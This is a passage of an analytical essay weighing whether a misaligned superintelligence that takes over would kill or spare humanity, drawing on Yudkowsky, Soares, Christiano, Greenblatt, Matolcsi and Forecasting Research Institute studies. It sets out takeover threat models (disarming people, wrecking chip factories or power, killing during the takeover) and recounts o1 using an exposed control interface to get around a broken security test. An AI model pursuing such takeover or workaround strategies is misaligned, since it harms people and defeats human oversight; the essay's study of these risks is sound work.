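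An AI could disarm people without killing them, though. Carl Shulman, another researcher who commented on the post, argues that several superintelligent AI police for each human would use little energy compared with human bodies. Yudkowsky estimates that the bodies of everyone alive use 800 gigawatts, about a fifth of current electricity generation. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could bring the chance of serious trouble from humans below one in a billion with less than a trillionth of its resources.

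A cruder method would be to destroy the chip factories and large data centres, which are few and easy to find. An AI could do this without killing many people. But millions of chips would still be in use elsewhere, and people might learn to do more with fewer, so the AI would have to keep checking. To be more certain, it could also cut off the electricity, but then most people in cities would probably die.

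All of these replies assume a very powerful AI. People would pose a greater threat to a weaker one, and it would have fewer ways to deal with them. Kim, a sceptic in the 2023 study, found some comfort in this, reasoning that the AIs most likely to attempt extermination are also the most likely to fail. Vincent, on the worried side, expected early systems to see humanity as a threat and destroy its centres of power to prevent retaliation, which would take a lot of destruction. Christiano also thinks that weak AIs might kill many people during a takeover, for example by carrying out threats.

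Kim's argument leaves out AIs that are strong enough to win a war against humanity but not yet strong enough to be safe without one. Pascal thought that an AI able to kill most people would be clever enough to wait until it was certain of killing everyone. But if the AI keeps getting more powerful, people become less of a threat while it waits, and it may end up with no need to kill them. The most dangerous period is probably before the AI has any factories in space. It might kill several billion people then and still leave the survivors behind for the asteroid belt later, as in the departure scenario.

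### Which of these could kill everyone

Ike, another sceptic, pointed out that about three-quarters of the people in Papua New Guinea, more than seven million, live in the countryside at subsistence level. They don't depend on a power grid or imported fertiliser. If an AI seized the world's industry to get started, or crippled it to disarm people, billions might die in the cities while these villagers lived much as before. This would be one of the worst events in history, but it would not be extinction unless the AI also hunted down the survivors or took their land.

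Heat and darkness would affect remote places like Papua New Guinea as well as cities like Paris. At 6 degrees of direct warming, some people might still survive near the poles, but two or three more doublings of the heat would leave nowhere habitable. A complete swarm around the Sun, with no gap to let light reach Earth, would stop harvests everywhere. A few groups with nuclear reactors and indoor farms might survive if the AI let them keep the reactors.

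Speed affects these dangers differently. Taking Earth's resources first benefits an AI most if it is racing a rival, while a patient AI with no competitors gains almost nothing from it. Heat becomes an emergency only if industry on Earth doubles within years instead of decades, since slower growth leaves plenty of time to move factories into space. Humans threaten the AI less as it gets stronger, so fast progress shortens the dangerous period. A swarm around the Sun would leave Earth just as dark whether it took thirty years to build or a thousand, unless the AI had some reason to let the light through.

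## Would an AI spare humanity if it cost almost nothing?

If an AI surrounded the Sun with collectors, Earth would keep its sunlight only if the AI arranged for it. The departure scenario therefore works only if the AI happens to want so little that its industry never approaches the limits of what Earth can bear, or if it has a reason to hold back. How strong that reason must be depends on how much the AI would give up by holding back.

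### The price of leaving Earth alone

In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guesses that sparing humanity would use between a trillionth and a billionth of an AI's resources. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. He thinks most societies would willingly pay far more to protect the environment, or to respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

An AI that spared humanity would lose resources mainly through delay. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) cites Toby Ord's estimate that about three galaxies a year become permanently unreachable, or one part in five billion of the reachable universe. That implies some 15 billion reachable galaxies, several times as many as Armstrong and Sandberg counted, but the share lost each year is almost the same in both estimates. A month's delay would lose the AI about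 one part in 60 billion, well within Christiano's range.

An AI could lose more by delaying if an alien civilisation is expanding towards us, because the aliens would take some of the space the AI would otherwise have reached first. Matolcsi thinks the nearest such civilisation is probably at least 100 million light years away, because if they were more common, one would already have taken Earth. He estimates that the AI would lose no more than one part in a hundred million for each year of delay. That is fifty times Ord's figure, but a month's delay would still lose it slightly less than a billionth.

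In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), published by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt also thinks that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's resources. But he points out that an AI could save people with even fewer resources. It could boil the oceans and keep everyone in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software, which might take a trillionth or less. An AI with only a very weak motive to spare people might choose one of these options, and then people would survive but lose the Earth.

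A billionth of the reachable universe is also a lot in absolute terms. It is four galaxies by Armstrong and Sandberg's count, or fifty stars for every person alive if each galaxy has a hundred billion stars. Even a trillionth is one star for every twenty people. An AI that cares less about each extra star the more it has may give these up easily. If it values the last star as much as the first, it will spare humanity only if it cares more about people than about hundreds of millions of stars, however many others it gets to keep.

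### The billionaire's $77

Yudkowsky's $77, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, is Earth's share of the Sun's light multiplied by the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire:

$$\$170{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times 4.54\times10^{-10} \approx \$77.18$$

The same conversion works for the other prices:

| What the AI gives up | Share | Out of $170 billion |
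|---|---|---|
| Christiano's lower estimate | 1 in a trillion | $0.17 |
| A month's delay, by Ord's figure | 1 in 60 billion | $2.83 |
| A year's delay, by Ord's figure | 1 in 5 billion | $34 |
| The sunlight that falls on Earth | 1 in 2.2 billion | $77 |
| Christiano's upper estimate | 1 in a billion | $170 |
| A year's delay with aliens competing | 1 in 100 million | $1,700 |
| A hole in a swarm at Mercury's distance | 1 in 70,000 | $2.4 million |

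The sunlight and the hole are measured as shares of the Sun's output, and the delays as shares of the reachable universe. An AI with billions of galaxies would lose little by giving up one star, so the delay would be a much larger loss. The sunlight would matter more to an AI that never left the Solar System.

The analogy works as a reply to people who expect the size of the Solar System to protect Earth. Arnault could easily afford to send you $77, but he still won't. Yudkowsky adds that even if Arnault spent his money at random, $77 at a time, he would run out in fewer than three billion purchases, and there are many more things than that to spend $77 on. He says he meant the analogy to show only this.

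Critics replied in the comments that the real Arnault does give money away. One put his donations at around $100 million, more than a million times $77, so anyone who predicted that he would spare a little for the less fortunate was right. Another pointed out that Arnault can't say yes to every stranger, since giving $77 to everyone alive would cost him over $600 billion, whereas the AI has only one Earth to spare. A third thought that asking to keep sunlight people already have is a more sympathetic request than asking for a present.

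One commenter defended Yudkowsky by imagining a distant successor, GPT-100, which asks why humans should get a planet when GPT-99, GPT-98 and all its other predecessors would want one too. By the figures above, though, a thousand claims as large as humanity's would use only a millionth of the AI's resources. A better defence is that Arnault donates to causes he has chosen, such as rebuilding Notre-Dame. Facts about Arnault can't settle whether an AI would choose humanity as a cause, because that depends on what the AI cares about.

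Yudkowsky also explains why he doesn't expect an AI's modest wants to save humanity. He says that if OpenAI built an AI that ran off into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He thinks companies can't train AIs to solve hard problems without making them tenacious. His example is a security test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a program that had never started because of a fault in the test. The model scanned the network, found a control interface that someone had left open, and used it to start a new copy of the program with a command that printed the secret it was looking for.

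The o1 example is good evidence that training produces persistence. It is weaker evidence that an AI will want every last bit of sunlight, since o1 was after one secret and needed nothing more after getting it. But we would have to be lucky enough that every powerful AI anyone builds is unambitious, and Yudkowsky is surely right that companies won't stop at the first one that is.

### Caring a little

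Christiano thinks the important question is whether an AI would care about humans even slightly, and he complains that Soares's post barely discusses it. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy, like human ones, and sees many ways it could come to care a little about the civilisation that created it. He could imagine lowering his estimate of the chance of this to 50%, but not to 10%. He also puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, mostly because AIs might fight a war with each other or weak AIs might resort to killing to win. He thinks it is possible but less likely that an AI would kill people for their resources because it didn't care about them at all.

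He concedes that an AI could also have a slight preference against sparing humanity. It might dislike people, or want to turn Earth in particular into a data centre.

Soares thinks that getting an AI to care a tiny bit is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. In *Niceness is unnatural* he argues that human kindness depends on many details of how human minds happen to work, and that a very different mind, with different details, is unlikely to develop anything people would recognise as niceness. Both men are reasoning from a single species. The only direct evidence available is that humans spend more than a trillionth of their income on weaker creatures, but humans evolved in families and tribes. Today's AIs did not, though they learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

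Even an AI that cared about humans might not keep any of them alive. Soares grants that an AI could well care a bit about something like humans, but suspects it would replace them with an improved version. He compares this to people who set out to preserve nature and end up redesigning it so that wild animals no longer suffer. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that an AI might be willing to pay the equivalent of a dollar for your survival, but once its machines start taking Earth apart, your air and food would have to be manufactured, which would cost more than a dollar.

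A reader of Greenblatt's notes used numbers to illustrate how an AI that cared slightly about people might choose. Suppose the AI loses one unit of value for each person it kills and gains a thousand for each star it uses. Killing eight billion people would then be as bad for it as losing eight million stars. The reader meant this as an example of an AI that would find it worth slowing down for humanity's sake. But even at Christiano's lower estimate, saving people would take a trillionth of the reachable universe, or about 400 million stars, so this AI would kill everyone. It would have to value each person about fifty times as much to spare humanity.

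Some people worry more about an AI that cares about humans in the wrong way. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay was troubled that people speak hopefully of AIs keeping humans alive and seldom mention outcomes worse than death. Others argued about whether humans would end up as pets. One thought being a happy pet was better than being dead, and another replied that pets have no say in how their lives go. An AI that cares slightly about people might keep them alive, but that care would not give them control over their future.

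Carl Shulman, who agreed with nearly all of Christiano's comment, thought the distinction between dying and losing control also affects how researchers should talk to the public. He argued that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who gets the distant galaxies. In his view, if an AI would probably leave humanity a small share of the universe, telling people they will almost certainly die is misleading, even if losing the rest would be a tragedy. Soares denied misleading anyone. He agreed that he shouldn't say "humanity will die" if he meant that people would be confined to the Solar System with primitive technology, but he considers that outcome, which is close to the departure scenario, unlikely.

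### Trade with humans

An AI that cared nothing for people might still find them useful. Economists use Ricardo's law of comparative advantage to argue that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In an example from Yudkowsky's essay, Freedonia needs 6 hours of work to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns and they don't trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes all the buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 hotdogs, it works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45.

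Freedonia saves an hour by trading with a less productive neighbour. But the example assumes the Sylvanians will keep living in Sylvania. If Freedonia could take their land and save two hours by using it, trade would no longer be its best option. Yudkowsky mentions horses, which could still pull things after people had cars, but whose work was often worth less than their hay. To live by trade, humans would have to produce more for the AI from their sunlight and land than the AI could produce from them, and he thinks it would be odd if they could.

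Soares adds that at some point an AI could use the atoms in your body to make a better trading partner, or a machine that needs no payment.

People might do better to strike a bargain early, while the AI still needs them to run its mines and chip factories, but it would be hard to make the AI keep its side later. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, another page of their book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence is unlikely to have anything like a human sense of honour, and that nobody could punish it for breaking its word. Shulman thinks people would still have some value to it for trade and science. He may be right, but an AI could learn a lot about humans from a few thousand of them, and it wouldn't have to study them on an intact Earth.

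### Mercy as a bet

Matolcsi's proposal gives an AI a selfish reason to spare humanity even if humans have nothing to offer it. He traces the idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. If humans build a superintelligence that shares their goals, and their descendants spread through the universe, Matolcsi wants those descendants to use a small part of what they gain to simulate many worlds on the verge of building advanced AI. Each simulation should be convincing enough to fool an AI that has only just taken over.

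Whoever runs the simulations then watches what each AI does. To pass, an AI must stop anyone from building a dangerous rival, and alter its own code so that it will never harm humans and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is real. An AI that passes gets ten planets in the real universe, while one that fails can expect at most a server to run on.

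An AI that really has taken over Earth can't tell that it isn't in one of these tests. Let $q$ be the probability it gives to being in one. If it spares humanity, it gains ten planets with probability $q$ and loses one, Earth, with probability $1-q$. Mercy is the better bet when

$$10q > 1-q, \quad\text{or}\quad q > \tfrac{1}{11} \approx 9\%$$

After making its promise, the AI is free to conquer the rest of the universe. Passing Matolcsi's test therefore closely resembles the departure scenario, except that the AI has to keep watch over Earth. An AI fails if it starts colonising space before making the promise, because colonising space would let it check whether its world is real.

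Matolcsi acknowledges that sparing humanity would mean giving up more than one planet, because the AI loses three galaxies for each year of delay. He would find out how much each simulated AI minds the delay and more than compensate it. He believes enough people would contribute to raise nearly one ten-millionth of humanity's future resources.

This is a form of acausal trade, a bargain between parties who can never communicate and who each act on a prediction of what the other will do. People in worlds where things went well give up some of their resources to save people in worlds where they went badly. Christiano also takes such bargains seriously, along with a related idea called evidential cooperation in large worlds. On that view, an agent's kindness to others is evidence that similar agents elsewhere are being kind too, which gives it some reason to be kind. Soares says the idea has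 seemed like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever he has looked at it closely.

Matolcsi's post is largely a reply to an earlier essay in which Soares argued against hopes of this kind. One of Soares's objections is that the AI has no reason to think its simulators want it to be nice to "the monkeys", since they might reward it for something else. Matolcsi answers that an AI wondering who would simulate Earth at this moment in its history would think first of humanity's descendants, and that it could learn from his post that some humans intend to reward mercy.

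The harder objection is that the successful worlds may not have enough to offer. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a chance event happens in some branch of the universe. Soares points out that a person can be unsure whether humanity will succeed even if nearly every branch from here ends the same way. If humanity were 75 coin tosses away from success, there would be only one successful branch for every $2^{75}$ failed ones, or about 4 × 10²². By Armstrong and Sandberg's count, the reachable universe has about 4 × 10²⁰ stars, so even if the successful branch gave up all of them, it could offer less than one star per failed branch.

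The proposal can work without success being common, but success must be much less rare than that. If the winners give up a ten-millionth of their resources, and sparing Earth delays each AI by a month, there must be at least one success for every 6,000 failures.

Matolcsi thinks 75 coin-tosses is far too pessimistic, given how much chance affects wars, elections and who falls ill. He also argues that the relevant branches include those that split off generations ago. Soares conceded that 75 coin-tosses might well be enough if they started fifty years back, because chance would then have changed who was born. But the different people in those branches would have a great many doomed worlds to rescue and no special reason to choose ours.

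The winners also might not keep their promise. Several commenters doubted that anyone alive now can bind their descendants to it, and one compared it to a child's vow to spend his adult fortune on comic books. Matolcsi himself worries that once he and his friends are safe, he may no longer think keeping it is worth ten planets.

Soares accepts that someone might pay an AI to treat humans well, and thinks the most likely buyers are aliens the AI meets as it expands. An AI that anticipated such a sale could copy people's brains before killing them and store the copies until it found a buyer. A commenter on Matolcsi's post made a similar point about an inherited work of art, which is worth keeping for a dollar a year in case someone wants it. The buyers might also prefer to deal with an AI that hadn't killed its creators, which would be a reason to keep people alive and unharmed. But if they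 only want the information, a recording would be enough.

Matolcsi calls his argument "a pretty strong case" against putting the chance that AI kills literally everyone above 80%. That seems too strong, because the argument works only if the AI takes simulations seriously, thinks of the right simulators, and wants something they would agree to give it. He acknowledges that each of these conditions could fail. He also expects the promise of planets to do little to protect people during the takeover itself, when the AI is in a hurry and could lose the whole universe.

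### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt is one of the few people to estimate the probability of each of these steps. If misaligned AIs take over, he expects about half the people alive to die and gives a 25% chance of extinction, by which he means the death of every human within 300 years as a result of the takeover. He defines death broadly, and also counts people whose brains an AI rewires without their consent so that they approve of it. He warns that these are "low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic.

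He begins with industrial expansion, which he thinks would kill everyone if nothing motivated the AI to prevent it. He gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, whether from its own preferences or because someone else would reward it. Then he allows a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough. The AI might be too impatient to wait a month, it might be in a race with other AIs, or it might simply never get round to it. (Human organisations, he notes, are very bad at looking after tiny priorities that have nothing to do with the rest of their work.) Multiplying the two gives

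$$0.85 \times 0.80 = 0.68$$

or roughly a 70% chance that people survive the expansion. He raises this to about 75% because the AI might have a much stronger motive, worth more than a thousandth of its resources, or might not want to expand quickly at all. That leaves a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

Other causes of death depend less on how few resources it would take to spare humanity. Greenblatt gives a 4% chance of extinction because the AI actively wants people dead, or wants to do something to them that amounts to killing them. If expansion hasn't already wiped everyone out, he expects the takeover itself to kill about a quarter of humanity on average, with a 5% chance that it kills everyone. An AI fighting for control may find a pandemic useful, and caring very slightly about people won't stop it when it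 could lose everything.

The result depends heavily on the 85%. The reader who proposed the example with stars put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. He gave 1% to preferences left over from training, because he thinks developers who could make an AI care about people in a way that survived superintelligence would probably have prevented the takeover as well. He gave another 1% to bargains with humans in other branches and 5–10% to bargains with aliens. With 12% in place of 85%, Greenblatt's multiplication gives people about a 10% chance of surviving the expansion.

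Neither figure comes from observation, and switching from one to the other changes the likely outcome from survival to extinction. Greenblatt also counts people as survivors if the AI keeps them in a shelter on a ruined planet, or if they agree to live on as software, so the chance that an AI leaves them on a habitable Earth must be lower than the 75% he gives for avoiding extinction.

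## What happened when forecasters and AI experts debated such scenarios?

Greenblatt and his reader gave very different probabilities for the same step, and neither had observations to base them on. In 2022 and 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, gave people with similar disagreements about AI months to debate one another. They disagreed almost as much at the end as at the start, but it is fairly clear from their arguments what divided them.

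### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and other dangers. The superforecasters had a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions resolved within two years. Over four stages, participants made their own forecasts and revised them in teams. The organisers gave prizes for written reasons that helped others forecast better.

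It is hard to reward people for correct forecasts about 2100, so for questions that far ahead the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what the other participants will say. Those who did this best tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. This supports the low estimates less than it seems to, because superforecasters beat the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

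The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, their figures were 2.13% and 12%. Dividing the first median by the second for each group suggests, very roughly, that superforecasters saw an 18% chance that an AI catastrophe would lead to extinction, and experts saw a 25% chance. The two groups differed much more about whether AI would cause a catastrophe.

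Most of what the teams wrote about an AI's incentives concerned the step from catastrophe to extinction. One team said the most common argument against extinction was the difficulty of killing all but 5,000 people. Another pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara, and that about ten thousand people belong to uncontacted tribes that need nothing from the rest of civilisation. A third expected an AI at war with humanity to attack only the people who could rival it. The team thought such an AI would have no more reason to hunt down villagers in Papua New Guinea than to exterminate the world's raccoons.

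One team came close to the departure scenario when it asked why AIs would see their resources "as being confined to earth" when there are far more elsewhere, in places where machines might have a natural advantage.

On the other side, some forecasters thought an AI might kill everyone to remove a threat or as a side effect. Their example was an AI that removes oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding. The goal is odd, but the example addresses the argument about remote villages, because the AI wouldn't have to find people to kill them.

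### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

Some participants were unimpressed by the tournament. One remembered a forecaster who, when asked how many humans would ever live in the future, gave a number below 100. Critics also suspected that many superforecasters had never properly heard the case for AI risk, and that a few months of discussion across dozens of questions couldn't make up for that.

The institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive study, published first as a report and later in the journal Risk Analysis as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). It brought together eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people who were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of the worried participants. Everyone appears under a pseudonym, beginning with A to K for sceptics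 and P to Z for worried participants.

The study ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median worried participant spent 31. Both sides argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. On these calls, both had to summarise the other's view before looking for questions that might change their minds. The sceptics also read a long series of essays on why AI could be dangerous and questioned experts from DeepMind and elsewhere.

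The sceptics' median forecast of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

The small drop in the worried participants' forecasts owed little to the debate. Six of them lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. A fourth moved some probability from catastrophe to AI takeover, which lowered their forecast of catastrophe without implying that people would have more control over their future.

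Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the explanation. At the end each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side had said for itself. (The size of the gap means less than it seems to, since the researchers chose these people because they disagreed.)

An event counted as an existential catastrophe only if humanity went extinct, or if the population stayed below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for a million years. If an AI took over, killed seven billion people and then went to the asteroids, the forecasters would have to record that no existential catastrophe had happened, as long as the billion survivors each produced more than $1,000 a year.

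This isn't the main reason for the sceptics' low numbers. The researchers also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median estimate was 32% in the worried group and 1% among the sceptics. So the sceptics doubted that AI would kill most people, let alone everyone.

### Goals that would lead an AI to kill everyone

Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. The median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried group. Rosenberg and colleagues think much of the remaining disagreement was about how long AI would take to surpass people at everything else and how likely it was to develop "goals that incentivize killing everyone". That phrase covers both an AI whose goal is to kill people and one that would accept their deaths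 in pursuit of another goal.

Gus, a sceptic, thought an AI might be just as happy doing pure mathematics as deciding that "these carbon things need squashing". Gus put the chance that a sentient AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and believed a few of the other sceptics would find that high. Blake compared how an AI might treat humans to how people treat cockroaches. People kill the ones in their kitchens, but nobody has tried to hunt down every cockroach on Earth, and most of them live nowhere near a house.

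Other sceptics thought violence and deception were too wasteful and risky to be an AI's usual methods. Ash pointed out that predators choose their fights carefully because attacking uses energy and can get them hurt. Dean argued that deceiving people would use up an AI's resources, and that people would probably catch an AI that was not yet superintelligent. One sceptic fully expected a superintelligence to take power, and said it would be upsetting in most cases if it didn't, because an AI trained on human data would have at least somewhat pro-human values.

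Stella, on the worried side, replied that an AI with a limited goal can still seek resources or try to protect itself, and that it's hard to design one that does neither. Somebody will eventually build an AI with an unlimited goal anyway, and AIs that are safe only because people have restricted what they can do may be unable to stop it. Learning from human data doesn't guarantee human values either. A person can learn to predict what an animal will do without thinking like the animal, and an AI might similarly learn to predict people, then behave quite differently in a situation that its training didn't cover.

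Teshi, who was also worried, declined to commit to any particular scenario. Humans shape most of the planet's surface today, far more than other mammals do, and Teshi expected an AI much more capable than humans to shape it according to its own aims.

Blake's cockroach comparison is a good answer to people who imagine an AI exterminating humanity out of hatred, but a weaker one to Teshi, because people have wiped out many species without hating them. The worried group started from the fact that large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived. Cockroaches are small, breed quickly and live on leftovers, but humans are more like the large mammals because they need farmland and a stable climate. Still, the history is less one-sided than this suggests, and one worried participant lowered their forecast after learning more about how often other species had died out once humans appeared.

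The sceptics also argued that human extinction would help an AI achieve only a small share of the goals it could have. The worried group thought it would help with most of them.

### Which outcome is the default?

Blake thought AI could develop in a nearly infinite number of ways, and that the worried group's forecasts were too high because they found disastrous paths far easier to picture than benign ones. On a call with Blake, Wesley agreed there were "loads of ways this could go" but thought "very few of them leave humans alive".

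Neither Blake nor Wesley could describe more than a tiny fraction of these futures, so their disagreement was about the ones nobody had thought of. Blake assumed that most of those would turn out tolerably, because the world is more complicated than people's theories about it and because humans are very good at looking after themselves. Wesley thought it was common sense to assume the opposite, because people are trying to build something powerful enough to kill everyone if it wanted to, they seem to be making progress, and they don't know how to control what it would want.

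Blake accused the worried group of overlooking futures like the departure scenario. But describing it to Wesley wouldn't settle much of the disagreement, because Wesley never denied that humans survive in some futures.

Teshi noticed that the two groups also calculated the risk in opposite ways. The sceptics listed the things that would have to happen for humanity to go extinct and multiplied their probabilities, which Teshi called "default-success". Teshi and many others on the worried side did the same for the things that would have to happen for humanity to survive, which Teshi called "default-failure".

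Suppose there are four steps on each list and someone gives every step a probability of one half. Multiplying the steps to extinction gives

$$P(\text{extinction}) = 0.5^4 \approx 6\%$$

and multiplying the steps to survival gives

$$P(\text{extinction}) = 1 - 0.5^4 \approx 94\%$$

A person who is equally unsure about everything can reach either answer by choosing which list to write. The first calculation assumes that extinction can happen only if all four steps occur, and the second makes the same kind of assumption about survival.

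The departure scenario is a fair objection to the second calculation. If the calculation counts solving alignment as a requirement for survival, a misaligned AI that goes away shows that it isn't strictly required. However, this alternative also depends on several conditions, since the AI must go away, leave Earth habitable, and have no reason to come back. Multiplying the probabilities of those conditions also gives a fairly small number.

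Steps can also depend on one another. An AI able to escape human control is probably good at most of what comes next, so the later steps to extinction are more likely once it has escaped than they look today. A sceptic who forgets this will underestimate the risk of extinction. A worried forecaster who treats the steps to survival as independent can likewise underestimate the chance of survival, because a society careful enough to get one of them right may well get others right.

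### The same argument on a podcast

Twenty-two people picked for their disagreement might not be typical. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied a much larger group, the guests on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show. They used three language models to break down what each guest said about AI into conclusions and premises, and to label each premise as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim or a value judgement. Two people checked 200 of the resulting arguments and had no reservations about 196.

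They found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. They compared every optimistic argument with every pessimistic argument by a different speaker, over nine thousand pairs, and looked for the points where each contradictory pair first diverged. On average, 40% of these points were claims about causes, 26% were forecasts, 19% were claims about current facts, and only 11% concerned values.

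Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, two AI researchers who appeared on separate episodes, both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with good AIs defending people against bad ones. Yampolskiy doesn't think such defences can be relied on forever, and humanity would not get a second chance if they failed to prevent extinction.

Koçak and colleagues summarise the debate as a disagreement about whether AI is an artefact that its makers can anticipate and control, or a process that develops in ways they can't foresee. Twelve pessimists described a misaligned superintelligence with goals that leave no place for humans. Ten optimists answered that there is no credible path to superintelligence any time soon, and others said that AI lacks the drives that would make it dangerous because it is designed rather than evolved. The departure scenario differs from both replies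 because it assumes, as the pessimists do, a superintelligence that is indifferent to people.

This supports the 2023 study's finding that the two sides mostly want the same outcomes but disagree about what will happen. It's weaker evidence about why they disagree, because the models could compare only what the guests said on air, and people don't always give the reasons that persuaded them.

### The next thousand years

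One participant in the 2023 study suggested asking about longer periods and a wider range of bad outcomes. The researchers therefore asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction, halve the population, or push people's average rating of their own lives below 4 out of 10. These were the median answers:

| Period | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
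| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

(The rows don't add up to the total because each figure is a separate median.)

The two groups nearly agree about the risk over a thousand years. The worried group expects the trouble to come this century, while the sceptics think the risk is spread over the whole period. James, a sceptic, said his view would be substantially different if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

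The two groups agreed far less about extinction. The worried group's median estimates for the period before 2100 were 12% for AI killing everyone intentionally and 3% for AI doing so unintentionally. The sceptics gave 0.02% and 0.01%. Much of what the sceptics feared over the longer period may be a future in which most people survive but are miserable.

The researchers also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the future. The median answer was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 in the sceptical group, where three of the eleven members said never. Although the sceptics expected powerful AI by 2100, they thought that some important tasks would still need humans, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to use the most powerful systems widely.

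The sceptics told the researchers that, instead of catastrophe, they expected AI to remain a tool, humans or other AIs to keep it under control, humans and machines to merge gradually, or civilisation to collapse and then recover. None of these scenarios involves an AI escaping and going to space. The sceptics' low forecasts for this century rested mainly on the belief that people would stay in charge, so they offer little support for the view that humans would lose control of AI and be left alone. Someone could accept all the sceptics' arguments about timing and still think that an AI that took over in 2450 would kill everyone.

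### What would change their minds

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's view of the main question, and looked for those that would resolve by 2030. For each of the most promising, forecasters estimated how likely the event was and what they would think about catastrophe if it happened. The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), or a similar organisation, would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI models can do three things:

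- devise effective strategies for copying themselves without human help;
- acquire resources effectively;
- avoid deactivation when operating "in the wild".

The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median worried participant gave it 25%. It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a worried participant.

It wouldn't bring them very close, though. Blake put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael, on the worried side, put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators found these abilities, Blake would go up to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, so they would disagree more than before. If evaluators didn't, Blake would go down to 0.196% and Yael to 19.4%, which is a gap of 19.2 points. The researchers combined the two forecasters' views of how likely the finding is into a single figure of 22%. The gap they should expect to have afterwards is therefore

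$$0.22 \times 30.3 + 0.78 \times 19.2 \approx 21.6\ \text{percentage points}$$

or about one point less than they started with. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, on which the question removes about 5% of it. Most of the benefit comes from the case where nothing happens. If years of progress went by without these abilities appearing, the worried group would relax a little.

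A positive finding would affect some of the other sceptics more, raising their median forecast from 0.1% to 1%. James would be less swayed, because a model might only barely have all three abilities and might never use them to harm anyone. Two worried participants, Zoe and Wesley, would find the news somewhat reassuring, because it would mean that evaluators were able to catch a dangerous model.

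The criteria for a positive finding are also open to argument. When the Forecasting Research Institute posted a summary on LessWrong, a reader objected that one of the detailed criteria was much harder to meet than the rest. The reader thought meeting it would take a team of human engineers if the model was designed to run on specialised hardware.

The hacks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in 2026 are closer to what the sceptics wanted to see than any theoretical argument. Gus had complained of "thought experiments not evidence", and in these cases AI systems broke into real computers. But breaking into another company's systems during a test doesn't show that a model can do what the question requires, which is to copy itself, pay for the computers it runs on and stay ahead of people trying to switch it off. Even if evaluators confirm all three abilities, that will show that an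 AI could escape and survive on its own. The departure and extinction scenarios both assume this, so the finding wouldn't favour either one.

The answers to other questions would push the groups further apart. One question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, would say by 2030 that their estimate of the risk had halved. If they did, the median worried participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. Gus explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me", so if their arguments weren't convincing now, it shouldn't count for much if they changed their minds. The sceptics said they would update their estimates if superforecasters became more worried.

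All these conditional forecasts are fragile. The researchers asked participants twice how likely a catastrophe would be if, by 2030, AIs had killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents. The worried participants' median forecast was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent about an hour, which is lower than their forecast without any incidents. Presumably some of them had thought of how governments might respond. It's hard to know what they would conclude if such incidents happened.

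### How the early forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions, all resolved by mid-2025, on AI and other subjects such as climate change. It finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall.

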